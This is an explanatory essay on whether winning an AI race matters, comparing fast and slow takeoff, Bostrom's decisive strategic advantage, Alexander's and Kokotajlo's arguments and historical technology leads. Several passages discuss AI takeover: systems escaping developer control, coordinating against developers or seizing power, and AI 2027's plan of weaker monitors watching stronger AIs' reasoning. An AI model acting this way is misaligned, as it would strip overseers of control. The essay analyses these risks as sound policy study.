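# Does winning an AI race matter? Fast takeoff, slow takeoff and the conditions for a decisive lead

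## What an AI race, a lead and a takeoff are

An AI race is a competition between companies or between countries to be the first to build AI systems that match or surpass people at most intellectual work. People who want to go fast usually say that whoever arrives first will gain an advantage that nobody can later undo. Critics reply that rivals catch up, or that the winner may not control what it has built. The two sides disagree, for example, about what would be different ten years later if one country or company built transformative AI six months before another. Transformative AI means AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

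A six-month lead in AI may matter very little if the second developer then catches up, or a great deal if the first developer uses that time to prevent the second from ever reaching the same point. The outcome depends mostly on how quickly AI is improving at the time and on what the leader can do before the lead runs out.

### Two races, and two ways of winning

Earlier technology races had a clearer finish. Axios' *AI's global race in the dark* (2025) contrasts the wartime race for the atomic bomb and the race to the Moon, whose goals anyone could understand, with the AI industry's race toward systems "smarter than people", which has no agreed definition of smart. Even the earlier races settled less than one might expect. The United States had the bomb first, then spent decades in a stalemate with the Soviet Union. The Soviet Union put the first person in space and the United States put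 the first on the Moon, but neither went any further for decades.

The race between countries is mainly between the United States and China, and winning it is official US policy. The White House titled its 2025 AI Action Plan "Winning the Race", as Arbel and Tokson (2026) recount in *The AI Race Isn't Real*. They think the contest is neither a race nor worth pursuing. Some AI companies also argue for a national lead. Anthropic (2026), which develops the Claude models, hopes that democracies can secure a "commanding lead" by 2028 and so avoid a neck-and-neck contest with the Chinese Communist Party.

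The race between companies differs from the race between countries because a government can tax a company, break it up or take it over. A company's engineers can also leave for a competitor. No government has comparable power over the United States or China, and both have nuclear weapons. One American company can therefore lose its lead to another in a month without changing the balance between the two countries. A country can also be well ahead while no company in it has a secure lead.

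"Winning" also has two meanings: being first and controlling the result. Control requires alignment, the work of making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers intend. A developer could build a superhuman system before anyone else and gain very little because the system does not do what its developers want. Being first also does not guarantee that a country does well afterwards. A commentary from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, describes a need to "win the AI future", which includes building power stations, reviving manufacturing and getting ordinary firms to use the technology.

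### Bostrom's argument: the length of takeoff against the gap between projects

The strongest claim about what a winner could gain comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) introduced the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. The EA Forum's encyclopedia entry *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that a technology capable of dominating the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. It adds that domination may require much more than the power to destroy, perhaps including safety from any present or future attack. For example, two nuclear powers can each destroy the other, but that ability doesn't let either one rule the other.

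Bostrom thinks that whether one project gets that far ahead depends on takeoff, the period in which AI goes from about the general ability of one ordinary adult to vastly exceeding all of humanity combined. AI Impacts, a research group, lists his three categories: a fast takeoff lasts minutes to days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries.

Two categories are enough for the question of racing, but the line between them is in a different place. A fast takeoff lasts days to months, which is too short for others to respond or catch up. A slow takeoff lasts years or more, and weaker systems change the economy along the way. It can still be very fast by historical standards.

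Bostrom then compares the length of takeoff with the lead, which is how far ahead the leader is in time. To find out how long leads usually are, he looked at how far the second superpower trailed the first in six military and space technologies of the twentieth century. The gaps were very roughly 49 months for the fission bomb, 36 for the fusion bomb, 4 for launching a satellite, 1 for launching a person, 4 for the intercontinental missile and 60 for the missile with several independently aimed warheads. If AI projects have similar gaps and takeoff lasts a week, the first project will almost certainly finish before the second begins. If takeoff lasts thirty years, many projects will go through it at the same time, even with gaps of five years. A takeoff of about a year could go either way.

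If two projects go through takeoff at the same time, one can still end up far ahead of the other. In Bostrom's model, a system's intelligence grows at a rate equal to the design effort going into it divided by how hard the system is to improve. People supply the effort at first. After a point he calls the crossover, the system itself supplies most of it, so each improvement adds to the effort going into the next. This loop, in which AI improves AI at an accelerating rate, is an intelligence explosion.

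Bostrom's example is a takeoff of one year with a lead of six months. Each project takes nine months to get from human level to the crossover and three more to reach strong superintelligence. The leader finishes in month 12. The follower, which started in month 6, reaches the crossover in month 15. For three months, the leader has a superintelligence while people are still doing most of the work of improving the follower's system. He thinks that would be enough time for the leader to disable the competing project.

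Diffusion, the spread of a technology from leader to followers by sale, copying, publication, hiring or theft, usually helps followers catch up. Bostrom accepts this and notes that in many of his six cases the laggard benefited from espionage and published information. But he doubts that this benefit grows steadily as the gap widens. A follower who is too far behind may be unable to use what it copies, because the leader's newer methods don't work on older equipment. An AI project run largely by AI would also have fewer employees for a rival to hire or bribe.

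The evidence on gaps is thin because it comes from only six cases, all involving bombs, rockets or both, which take factories and test sites. Bostrom acknowledges that mathematical discoveries may be closer to AI. His example is public-key cryptography, where British government cryptographers had the two central ideas in the early 1970s and academics published theirs in 1976 and 1978. The lag was again a few years, and the people involved did not know they were in a race.

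*Superintelligence 6*, part of a reading guide to the book *Superintelligence*, reports that the economist Robin Hanson found it implausible that one project would quickly match the capacity of the whole world. In the comments on another instalment, *Superintelligence 7* (KatjaGrace, 2014), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano agreed that very fast changes in capability would lead to a decisive strategic advantage, especially if they surprised most of the world. Without such changes, he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional.

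### What "slow" means

*Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018) defines slow takeoff by the growth of world output rather than by intelligence. A takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles. Likewise, an eight-year doubling should come before a two-year one. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19% a year. World output now grows at around 3% a year and takes over twenty years to double, so even a slow takeoff in this sense would be by far the fastest growth in history.

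Christiano expects a slow takeoff because people generally build a slightly worse version of a thing before they build the thing itself. A slightly worse version of extremely powerful AI would have almost as large an effect, so the world would already be changing rapidly when the stronger system arrived. On the fast view, the world would still look much as it did before. This is why Christiano wrote that slow takeoff means AI has a larger impact, sooner.

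In a written exchange (Yudkowsky and Christiano 2021), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects a fast takeoff, called that phrase disingenuous. He argued that people who expect a slow takeoff usually predict later dates for AI's large effects. The effects come "sooner" only relative to when superintelligence becomes reachable, and the two sides disagree about when that will be. He also rejected the inference from "almost as good" to "almost as much effect". He estimated that chimpanzees have at least 95% of the human brain's machinery but nowhere near 10% of the human effect on the planet. Christiano replied that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas AI developers will be trying to make AI useful. Neither analogy settles the question, because each depends on whether the next improvements in AI are more like extra horsepower or more like the step from ape to human.

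Raemon (2024), in *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"*, argues that Christiano's "slow" means smooth, and that a smooth takeoff may well finish at an earlier date than a sudden one. This is because developers can use AI for AI research as soon as it becomes useful, and if that doesn't happen until the end, they have to do most of the research without it.

A takeoff can pass Christiano's test and still feel abrupt to the people living through it. *A slow takeoff might still look fast*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a case in which AI output is added to human output and triples every year. If human output stays at 1, total output is about 1.01 four years before AI draws level. Total output then grows by roughly 2%, 7%, 20% and 50% over the next four years, and doubles from 2 to 4 in the fifth. With a little ordinary growth in human output,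 total output would also have doubled over the first four years, so the takeoff counts as slow. Yet growth would have looked close to normal in the first year, and the year in which output doubles would begin only three years after that first year ended.

Some measures of takeoff use AI's capabilities instead of world output. The slides *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?* separate how fast AI's capabilities improve from how fast its impact on the world grows. In *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff*, Tom Davidson measures the time from AI that can do 20% of the world's cognitive tasks to AI that can do all of them. Assuming that fully capable AI arrives by 2100, he gave about a 10% chance that this takes under three months (a figure he called especially shaky), 25% that it takes under a year, and 50% that it takes under three years. When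 he counted tasks in AI research instead, the chance of under a year fell to about 10%. The blog post *Davidson on takeoff speeds* compares his picture to Mount Everest, whose slopes are continuous but dangerously steep.

Davidson's first set of odds, taken at face value, implies a chance of between 10% and 25% that a six-month lead outlasts the whole takeoff. But his takeoff ends when AI can do all the cognitive work people do, which is earlier than Bostrom's endpoint of AI far beyond human ability.

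### A lead in months and a lead in capability

The capability advantage from a six-month lead depends on the rate of progress. Suppose capability doubles every D months, and the follower now has the capability the leader had L months ago. The leader's capability has since doubled L/D times, so it is now 2^(L/D) times the follower's.

| Lead | Doubling every 12 months | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every month |
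|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.2 times | 1.7 times | 8 times |
| 6 months | 1.4 times | 2.8 times | 64 times |
| 12 months | 2 times | 8 times | 4,096 times |

In the middle row, the follower is six months behind in every column, but in the last column the leader's system is 64 times as capable as the follower's. If doublings get quicker over time, the leader reaches the quicker doublings first, so the capability ratio grows while the lead in months stays the same, as in Bostrom's one-year example. If progress levels off at some ceiling, the follower reaches the same ceiling six months after the leader and the ratio falls back to 1. A large lead in capability can therefore be brief, and its value depends on what the leader does while it lasts.

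Capability has no natural unit, although the formula treats it as if it did. Doubling times vary considerably depending on what researchers measure. A system that scores 64 times higher on some scale, such as the length of task it can finish, is not necessarily 64 times better at disarming a rival.

### Speed and permanence

How fast takeoff happens and how long a lead lasts are separate questions, though people often argue as if answering one settled the other. A temporary lead ends when rivals copy, buy or rediscover what the leader has. A permanent lead is one that rivals no longer have any way to close. Either kind of lead can occur with a fast or a slow takeoff, which gives four combinations.

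Bostrom's frontrunner is a project with a fast takeoff and a permanent lead. It finishes before anyone can react and then stops the others from finishing.

A fast takeoff with a temporary lead is less familiar, but the atomic bomb came close to it. Christiano counts nuclear weapons as the biggest exception to his rule that weaker versions come first, yet the American monopoly on them lasted only four years. To extend it, some prominent intellectuals called for threatening or launching a first strike on the Soviet Union. The American government instead proposed an international agency to control nuclear technology, the Baruch plan of 1946, and Stalin refused. An AI developer could likewise jump far ahead over a summer and see a rival steal or repeat the work by winter, before it had used its lead to achieve anything lasting.

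If takeoff is slow and the lead is temporary, rivals have years to catch up, and being first brings profits and prestige for a while.

The last combination, a slow takeoff with a permanent lead, is counterintuitive because gradual change seems to give everyone time. Daniel Kokotajlo argued in 2019 that a soft takeoff could still end in a decisive strategic advantage. RAND, an American research institute, describes an economic route to a lasting lead, in which the leader deploys AI widely and reinvests its earnings until the lead becomes self-reinforcing. After that point, better policy and market competition are not enough for a rival to catch up.

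## The view that winning matters little in either kind of takeoff

In *Thursday assorted links* (March 2023), the economist Tyler Cowen complained that the blogger Scott Alexander had criticised his views on AI without considering "the all-critical China argument". This is usually the argument that if America slows down, China will get there first. Alexander, who says he isn't an AI policy person, responded in *Most Technologies Aren't Races* (2023). He divides the future into cases and argues that in each of them it matters little who gets there first.

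### Alexander's three cases

Suppose AI is an ordinary transformative technology, about as important as electricity, cars or computers. Thomas Edison got rich from electricity, but this didn't give his descendants control of the world or America any particular advantage over other countries. Karl Benz and Henry Ford got rich from cars, and Mannheim and Detroit still make them, but Toyota and Tesla now matter just as much. It's hard to say who won the computer race. The candidates range from Charles Babbage to Bill Gates, and most of the world's chip manufacturing ended up in Taiwan. None of these technologies changed the balance of power much, and every developed country now has all three. Alexander adds that nobody in Washington bases car policy on a fear that better Chinese family cars will lead to better Chinese tanks.

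In Alexander's extreme example of a fast takeoff, Americans go to bed with China six months ahead and wake up to find that it has fusion power, nanotechnology and starships. He agrees that this would be a real race, because one side would cross a threshold first. But he thinks the winner would lose control of its AI. Developers normally find and fix the problems in one version of a system before they build the next. They would have no chance to do this with an AI that rewrites its own code many times in a night and goes from level N to level N + 1,000,000.

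The remaining possibility is that takeoff is fast and the AI still does what its developers want. Alexander expects this to create so much wealth that it would hardly matter who was in charge. He thinks Xi Jinping put Uyghurs in camps because he feared a revolt, and that nobody could revolt against a ruler who controlled a technological singularity (a burst of progress worth thousands of years of ordinary invention), so Xi would have no reason to build camps. Any ruler who isn't "actively a sadist" could let people enjoy what the AI produces. Alexander admits that his argument depends heavily on this condition, but he thinks Xi, Joe Biden and Mark Zuckerberg would all meet it.

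Alexander claims that the difference between rulers is too small to justify a lower chance that humanity survives, though he doesn't claim that all rulers are equally good. Suppose, for illustration, that racing raises the better side's chance of winning from 50% to 60%, and that there would be no risk of extinction without the race. If life under the worse side is worth 99% as much as life under the better side, racing stops being worthwhile once it adds about 0.1 percentage points of extinction risk. If life under the worse side is worth half as much, the limit is about 6 points, and if it is worth nothing, the limit is about 17 points. To reject Alexander's conclusion, someone has to say how bad the worse winner would be and how much danger the race adds.

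Alexander wrote the essay mainly against people who "want to have it both ways". They say that alignment isn't worth worrying about because AI is just another technology, and also that working on alignment would make America lose the race. If AI is just another technology, America can copy whatever China builds, and a delay does little harm. If winning the race matters above all else, AI must be powerful enough for alignment to matter a great deal. This criticism holds in either case, but it assumes there are no others.

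### Nuclear weapons and stealth bombers

Alexander thinks people remember the race for the atomic bomb because nuclear weapons are a binary technology. A country either has them or doesn't, and there is no slightly worse version that destroys only half a city. Most technologies vary by degree. When the United States invented stealth bombers, its enemies had planes that were slightly worse and slightly less stealthy. He thinks AI is like the stealth bomber in every scenario except a sudden takeoff, because a developer two years behind would have a slightly worse AI rather than none.

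But a two-year gap leaves the leader's system 4 times as capable as the follower's if capability doubles every year, and 64 times as capable if it doubles every four months. Even when a technology's power comes in degrees, the second-placed country's version can be nearly useless against the leader's. Nuclear weapons are also less binary than Alexander suggests. Bostrom's list of gaps between the superpowers has separate entries for the fission bomb, the fusion bomb and the missile with several warheads, so a country could have nuclear weapons and still be years behind.

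Another problem with the stealth bomber example is that Arbel and Tokson, who also think the AI race is a mistake, name stealth aircraft and extreme ultraviolet lithography, the method of printing the finest circuits on computer chips, as the strongest counterexamples to their view that technical knowledge leaks. The leaders in both fields have stayed ahead for decades. Arbel and Tokson attribute this to the factories, capital and hands-on manufacturing knowledge that these products require, whereas AI advances spread through published papers, public access to models and hiring. This distinction is fair for algorithms but weaker for AI as a whole, because the largest systems run on chips that only this kind of lithography can make, and Arbel and Tokson themselves think a lasting American lead would come from chip design, lithography, data centres and power stations.

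Alexander's historical examples also leave out the countries that didn't catch up. "Developed country" partly means a country that has electricity, cars and computers, so it isn't surprising that all developed countries have them. The examples also don't show how long catching up took. A technology that every rich country has today may have taken decades to reach some of them.

Alexander asks only what would follow if AI were ordinary, without claiming that it will be. The best-known argument that it will be is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. *AI is not normal technology*, a critique on LessWrong, suggests that the essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true.

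### The exceptions Alexander grants

The first exception is a war fought while one side is ahead. British codebreaking machines may have briefly shifted the balance of power in the Second World War, and according to Alexander, America's short monopoly on the atomic bomb was enough to win the war. In peacetime, he says, a country that falls behind "can just steal the tech and catch up".

He calls such a war "badly timed", but the timing may not be a matter of luck, because a lead can itself cause a war. Alexander makes this point in *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, which he wrote after helping with *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario about how superintelligence might arrive. A country that gets superintelligence first has a strong incentive to use it right away. A country that expects to get it three months later has a strong incentive to prevent that, perhaps by bombing data centres. On this account,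 a war is most likely when the lead is large enough to decide the war.

Alexander's other exception is for a careful developer that has worked out how to align AI. He would want that company to reach the dangerous level of capability before companies that didn't care, though his first choice would be for everyone to adopt its solution. In 2023 he called the question academic, since nobody knew how to align AI. But a company can believe it is more careful than its competitors without having solved alignment, so many developers could claim this exception.

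### Between an ordinary technology and an overnight takeoff

The argument covers every possibility only if AI is either about as important as electricity or powerful enough to transform the world overnight. Tom Davidson's estimates, described above, imply about a 40% chance of a takeoff that lasts between three months and three years. Such a takeoff could be fast enough for a lead to matter and slow enough for people to correct some of their mistakes.

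Alexander himself describes this kind of takeoff in *Tales of Takeover in CCF World*, which is based on Davidson's model. In this scenario, progress is continuous and no single AI gets far ahead of the others. People hand over more and more of the economy to millions of AI assistants, and the transition takes three or four years. There are more warning signs than in an overnight takeoff, and people can recover from their first few alignment failures, though they have to do it "half-blind".

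Countries in this scenario still have reasons to compete, because falling behind is dangerous. The United States might put AIs in a few important positions to gain an advantage over China, China might do the same, and both might leave alignment for later. If both keep up, the AIs may win instead of either country. Alexander compares the two countries to Native American leaders who asked the British for military help in a civil war, which forced the other side to ask the French. Everyone could see where this was leading, but they couldn't coordinate to stop it, and Europeans ended up owning the country.

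By 2025 Alexander had moved further from his earlier argument. *AI 2027* describes a takeoff of about a year, driven mostly by better software, and humanity survives in one of its two endings. *My Takeaways From AI 2027* treats superintelligence as a decisive strategic advantage "in the same sense as nukes". In that scenario, a lead of a few months matters and loss of control isn't certain, a combination the 2023 essay leaves out. In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, he accepts that the more important AI is, the more it matters that the free world gets it first, but argues that safety rules would shorten the lead too little to worry about.

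*Catastrophe through Chaos* describes a similar middle case much more pessimistically. In its scenario, developers can align their systems well enough to gain a major strategic advantage, but they don't know how to align a superintelligence reliably. Takeoff is slow enough for people to keep a lot of influence. The result resembles the tension of the Cold War combined with the confusion at the start of the First World War. Every government and company acts understandably, but the outcome is still an irreversible catastrophe.

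A slower takeoff isn't necessarily safe. *How do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes* gives the main reason for optimism: researchers can test weaker systems before stronger ones become able to cause a catastrophe, and a small step up from a system known to be safe is less likely to go badly wrong than a large one. But a slower takeoff has more steps, and if each of ten steps carries a 2% chance of disaster, the total risk is about 18%. *Nice-ish smooth takeoff probably kills us in a few decades* is more pessimistic. It describes a gradual takeoff in which AI is roughly aligned at first and the Earth is a protected zone, and still predicts that ordinary humans will die out within decades because they can't keep up with an economy run by much faster minds. If that is right, a middle-length takeoff only delays the loss of control.

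Some of the people Alexander criticises could also defend their position by appealing to the middle case. They can consistently believe that AI won't become godlike overnight and that being a year behind would still be a serious problem, but they would have to give up the claim that AI is just like electricity.

### Whether a fast takeoff means losing control

Alexander supports his claim about fast takeoff partly by saying that everyone he knows who believes in fast takeoffs also expects AI to go disastrously wrong. Even if that is true, it doesn't show that one belief follows from the other. In *Davidson on takeoff speeds*, he sorts forecasters into two schools. The one based at the foundation Open Philanthropy expects AI to rise gradually, with many powerful systems and a possibly survivable outcome. The one based at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) expects a sudden rise,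 a single dominant system and a catastrophe. Each school combines three separate beliefs. MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027* (2025), for instance, praises the scenario for emphasizing AI that improves itself, and also says that paths through superintelligence currently look doomed.

Someone can hold one of these beliefs without the other, since how quickly AI improves is a different question from how hard it is to give AI the right goals. If alignment turned out to be easy, a fast takeoff could go well. An AI that shared its developers' aims would also try to give its successor those aims, and it might be better at this than its developers. This only helps if the first AI has the right aims, and its developers would have little time to find out.

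The surviving branch of *AI 2027* shows one way that developers might stay in control. The companies decline to let their AIs think and communicate in an internal code that is faster and richer than English but that no person can read, and they accept less capable systems as a result. Weaker AIs, too limited to plot anything themselves, monitor the stronger ones' reasoning and messages. The stronger AIs never manage to coordinate against their developers, and they invent better alignment methods while people are still in charge. The scenario, which Alexander co-wrote, is fiction, so it isn't evidence that the plan would work. But its takeoff lasts about a year, which gives people time to notice a problem and change course. They would have no time in the single-night takeoff that Alexander uses as his example, so his claim is strong there, but it gets weaker as a fast takeoff lengthens to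 several months.

### Who rules after a singularity

If control holds, Alexander's conclusion depends on his claim that almost any ruler would do. His argument about the camps assumes that nobody can revolt, which also means that nobody can get rid of a bad ruler. Today a dictatorship can end when the dictator dies or the army changes sides. A ruler with an obedient superintelligence might not have to worry about the army, and perhaps not about dying. The condition that the ruler isn't a sadist then has to hold for that ruler's whole reign and for every successor.

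A ruler may also repress people who pose no threat, in order to impose a religion or an ideology on them. Alexander accepts that some ideologues would fail his test, but he thinks they are far from the cutting edge of AI. That may change, especially if followers catch up as easily as he expects.

He was less relaxed about this in 2025. *My Takeaways From AI 2027* says that whoever controlled an AI more persuasive than any human would have more political power than anyone has ever had, and that an autocrat with such an AI could persuade everyone to support him. *It’s 2030 and we fucked up* (2026) lists a takeover by a few people as a danger separate from misalignment, along with the use of AI to turn democracies into authoritarian states. *All Watched Over* (2026) suggests that power could end up with a few organisations, or with the AI itself, by default, because the most capable systems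 are becoming so large that few can afford them. Inference Magazine's *AI 2027*, a review of the scenario, notes that even in the better ending, power is concentrated among those who own or control the AI.

These risks don't straightforwardly favour racing. The takeover in *It’s 2030 and we fucked up* happens inside the United States or another country that is now a democracy. An American victory over China would do nothing to prevent that, and it might leave whoever took over with fewer foreign rivals.

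The abundance part of Alexander's argument is stronger. *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* raises concerns about what happens to people without capital, but it agrees that material poverty isn't the main risk. If American billionaires gave 1% of their wealth to people in other countries, their wealth would have to double 16 times, or grow roughly 70,000-fold, before that 1% could give everyone on Earth the equivalent of $500,000. If the economy doubled every few months, this would take a few years.

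People could be comfortable and still have no say, however. *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, Alexander's reply to an essay on inequality, explains how wealth rankings could become fixed. Once AI does all the work, including starting companies, nobody can rise by working. Everyone has equally good AI investment advice, so every fortune grows at the same rate, and whoever was richest at the start stays richest forever. *On owning galaxies* raises the opposite concern, that property rights might not survive a singularity at all. If they didn't, Alexander's assurance that there will be enough star systems for everyone would depend on the goodwill of whoever controlled those systems.

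Alexander hasn't changed his mind about the odds. In *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership*, he calls capture by oligarchs a "tiny shoreline" between an ocean of annihilation and a continent of plenty, and he thinks most people would be fine even under oligarchs. There have never been rulers who couldn't be overthrown, so nobody has any evidence about them. But if permanent tyranny is even reasonably likely under the worse winner, the 99% in the earlier calculation is much too high. Who wins would then matter a good deal, and Alexander would have to rely more on the claim that racing greatly increases the risk of extinction.

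### A race without a finish line

Some critics of racing dispute the word "race". The EA Forum's encyclopedia entry *AI race* describes a technology race as winner-take-all, meaning that the first team to develop the technology gets all or most of the benefits. Arbel and Tokson deny that the contest between the United States and China is like this. They describe military AI as a steady accumulation of dangerous capabilities with no end point, unlike the race to the Moon. They think a country could win for good only by using its lead to conquer its rival, to destroy the rival's ability to do AI research, or to threaten annihilation credibly enough to make it submit permanently. Arbel and Tokson say that American politicians who have this in mind should tell voters they are proposing a war.

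Dan Wang, who writes about Chinese technology, reaches a similar conclusion in *2025 letter*. He thinks belief in a decisive strategic advantage helps to explain why the United States restricted chip exports to China in 2022. The controls might push Chinese companies to invent their own alternatives, but this hardly matters to someone who expects the competition to be over in a few years. Wang doubts it will end that soon. If American companies build a superintelligence, he expects Chinese ones to follow closely, so the American advantage would have to be decisive at once. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* argues that as good models become cheap and plentiful, the advantage goes to whoever uses them best across the economy, and that the search for an "elusive AGI finish line" distracts from this.

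Sam Roggeveen, in the Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?*, is less sure. He thinks it mattered enormously who got the atomic bomb first during the Second World War, because the war would have gone differently if Nazi Germany, Japan or the Soviet Union had built it before America, but that coming second, third or fourth made less difference in the Cold War. So he thinks the importance of winning an AI race depends on whether AI will be a more important weapon than the nuclear bomb, and on whether America and China are already in a struggle for survival or only competing for advantage.

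Alexander agrees that an overnight takeoff would have a finish line but argues that crossing it first would be worth little, whereas Arbel and Tokson argue that there is no finish line. Katja Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, objects that going fast may not be in a competitor's interest even if it cares only about itself. She thinks we have to check what the companies would gain by winning before concluding that they are in a race, even though they say they are racing and behave as if they were.

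The two arguments also fail under different conditions. Alexander's fails if takeoff is fast enough for a lead to matter but slow enough for the leader to stay in control. The no-finish-line argument fails if the leader can't be caught after passing some threshold. Arbel and Tokson consider self-improving AI as a possible threshold, but argue that the lead would last only if self-improvement produced exponential growth. They expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity instead. They accept that superintelligence could bring enormous strategic advantages, but say that building it before anyone knows how to align it would be a race toward "a brick wall". This is Alexander's argument about losing control, so their argument also depends on alignment failing if AI becomes powerful enough.

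A contest with no finish line can still have a leader who stays in front. Economic growth has no finish line, yet a country that grows faster than its neighbours for long enough ends up far richer than they are. Arbel and Tokson accept that an American lead in AI is worth having, and they compare it to a lead in any other globally competitive industry. That comparison is reasonable if the lead stays about the same size or shrinks, but poor if being ahead this year makes it easier to get further ahead next year.

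## The view that a lead can be decisive without a sudden jump

People who expect a gradual takeoff usually expect rivals to stay close together throughout. *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo, 2019) accepts a gradual takeoff but argues that one project could still get far enough ahead to dominate the world. Kokotajlo took his picture of takeoff from Paul Christiano, who had said the future would be "like the Industrial Revolution but 10x-100x faster". Kokotajlo gave a chance of 30% or more that, in such a future, a single AI project, or a single AI, could gain a decisive strategic advantage if it wanted one.

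The 30% applies only if takeoff is gradual. Scott Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports that Christiano gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance. If both figures are right, there is at least a 20% chance that takeoff is gradual and leaves one project able to dominate.

Kokotajlo wasn't recommending a race. He worried that an unaligned AI inside the leading project might take over. He also thought that a project with an aligned AI might choose to help the United Nations enforce a ban on unauthorised projects instead of taking over itself. According to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, he has since co-written *AI 2040*, a policy roadmap that recommends delaying superintelligence and making American and Chinese AI research transparent enough to prevent a race.

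### Rating countries like chess players

Kokotajlo compares the military strength of countries using Elo ratings, which chess organisations use to rank players. In the standard formula, the higher-rated player's chance of winning, ignoring draws, is 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)), where d is the gap between the two ratings. That is 50% for equal ratings and about 91% for a gap of 400 points. He guesses that the Axis powers in 1941 were about 300 points below the rest of the world combined, which would have given them about a 15% chance of winning. He puts Germany in 1939 about 400 points above Poland, and Poland at least 400 above Luxembourg.

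He thinks Germany in 1939 was about 400 points stronger than the entire world of 1910, and asks the reader to imagine the havoc it would cause if all of it arrived in 1910. More generally, he claims that on several occasions in the last 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the whole world of 30 years earlier. In a dogfight between planes built 30 years apart, he says, only a shortage of ammunition would limit the newer ones. He also says that any great power of 1910 could have taken all of Africa, Asia and South America if the other great powers hadn't resisted.

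If so, a country 30 years ahead of everyone else could have taken over the world. No country ever got that far ahead, because several were always near the front and kept each other in check.

These ratings are all guesses, and Kokotajlo says he is not a historian. Chess ratings are calculated from the results of many games, but these ratings can't be, because no country has ever fought an earlier version of itself.

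### Ironclads, tanks and conquistadors

Kokotajlo's first example is warships. He says that iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, and that one ship of the new type could defeat a whole combined fleet of the old type. The battle of Hampton Roads, in the American Civil War, is a fair test of this. On 8 March 1862, the Confederate ironclad *Virginia* destroyed two wooden Union warships, whose shots did little damage to its armour. The Union ironclad *Monitor* arrived that evening and fought the *Virginia* to a draw the next morning.

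The first day supports Kokotajlo's claim about old and new ships. The second shows how short such a lead can be when both sides are building the same thing. Britain and France were just as close. France launched its first seagoing ironclad in 1859, and Britain launched one in 1860. A commenter on Kokotajlo's post recalled a similar pattern in the later battleship era, when every country with the necessary shipyards switched to the new design and the arms race started over.

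Defeating a fleet is also easier than conquering the world. Another commenter argued that 1939 Germany depended on imported fuel and materials that the world of 1910 couldn't have supplied, so its tanks would have run out of fuel. Kokotajlo replied that Germany would have overrun western Europe first, or reorganised its economy within a year or two, but he later conceded the critic might be right. The same critic cited the American invasion of Afghanistan, where most of the serious weapons dated from a war that ended in 1989. The United States was far ahead in technology and wealth, but the invasion still ended in political defeat.

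Kokotajlo finds Hernán Cortés's conquest of Mexico the most persuasive colonial case. He roughly guesses that Cortés landed with less than 1/100,000th of the region's population and income, and Cortés ruled the region three years later. But Spain was much more than 30 years ahead of the Aztecs in guns, ships and steel, so the conquest can't show whether a 30-year lead is enough. Cortés also had thousands of allies from Tlaxcala and other cities that hated the Aztecs, and smallpox killed many of the defenders. The conquest is better evidence that a small group with some advantages can take over a large society by recruiting people inside it.

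### From thirty years to a few months

Kokotajlo then converts 30 years into the lead needed during takeoff. If everything happens 10 times faster than in the Industrial Revolution, three years should be worth 30. If everything happens 100 times faster, 0.3 years should be enough. The speed-up a leader needs is therefore 30 divided by its lead in years.

| Lead | Worth at 10 times the speed | Worth at 100 times the speed | Speed-up needed to make it worth 30 years |
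|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 30 years | 300 years | 10 times |
| 1 year | 10 years | 100 years | 30 times |
| 6 months | 5 years | 50 years | 60 times |
| 4 months | 3.3 years | 33 years | 90 times |

In Kokotajlo's scenario, the leading AI companies "go quiet" early in takeoff, and investors or governments give them almost unlimited money. The leader starts a year ahead, but spying, selling and leaks cut its lead to six months. He says this is like a lead of 15 to 150 years during the Industrial Revolution, but he has miscalculated. At 10 to 100 times the speed of the Industrial Revolution, six months is equivalent to 5 to 50 years, and 15 to 150 years would be right for a lead of 18 months.

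The slip makes his scenario look much stronger than it is. Suppose the speed-up is equally likely to fall anywhere between 10 and 100 on a logarithmic scale, so that 10 to 20 is as likely as 50 to 100. A six-month lead would then be worth at least 30 years about 70% of the time on his figures, but only about 22% of the time on the corrected ones. A leader that kept its full one-year lead would gain at least 30 years about half the time.

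The conversion also assumes that everything a conqueror needs speeds up together. A commenter on Kokotajlo's later review of the post pointed out that new ideas in software turn into new abilities unusually easily, but that an AI project has to turn those abilities into something besides software before it becomes a strategic threat. A project might do 50 years' worth of programming in six months and still have to wait for factories to produce its weapons.

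### Pulling ahead without inventing the most

Even if a few months' lead would be decisive, critics say no project could get one, because it would have to innovate faster than the rest of the world combined. Kokotajlo answers with a simple model in which projects discover innovations and decide whether to publish or hoard them. Each project can use all public innovations plus those it has hoarded.

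For example, suppose the rest of the world publishes 90 ideas a year, the leading project discovers 10 and the second-placed project discovers 9, and both keep their discoveries secret. Both can use the published ideas, so the leader gains 100 ideas a year and its rival gains 99. The leader makes less than a tenth of all discoveries, yet it has more ideas available than anyone else, and its advantage over its rival grows by one idea every year.

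Kokotajlo adds that the gap should widen faster in an intelligence explosion, because a project with more ideas would also discover new ones more quickly.

Christiano objected that most companies use each other's private innovations by paying for them. A project that refuses to sell its own has less money to buy others' innovations, so it may have fewer usable ideas than competitors who trade. The model leaves out such trade because every innovation in it is either free to everyone or available only to its inventor.

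### Spies, sales and coalitions

The model also depends on the leader keeping its secrets. Kokotajlo claims that even if research speeds up 10 to 100 times, leaks and successful spying will increase only a little, because they depend on people and institutions that will be much the same as now. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to make its first bomb. If copying an AI project took four years while research ran at 10 times the normal speed, the leader would gain the equivalent of 40 years of normal research.

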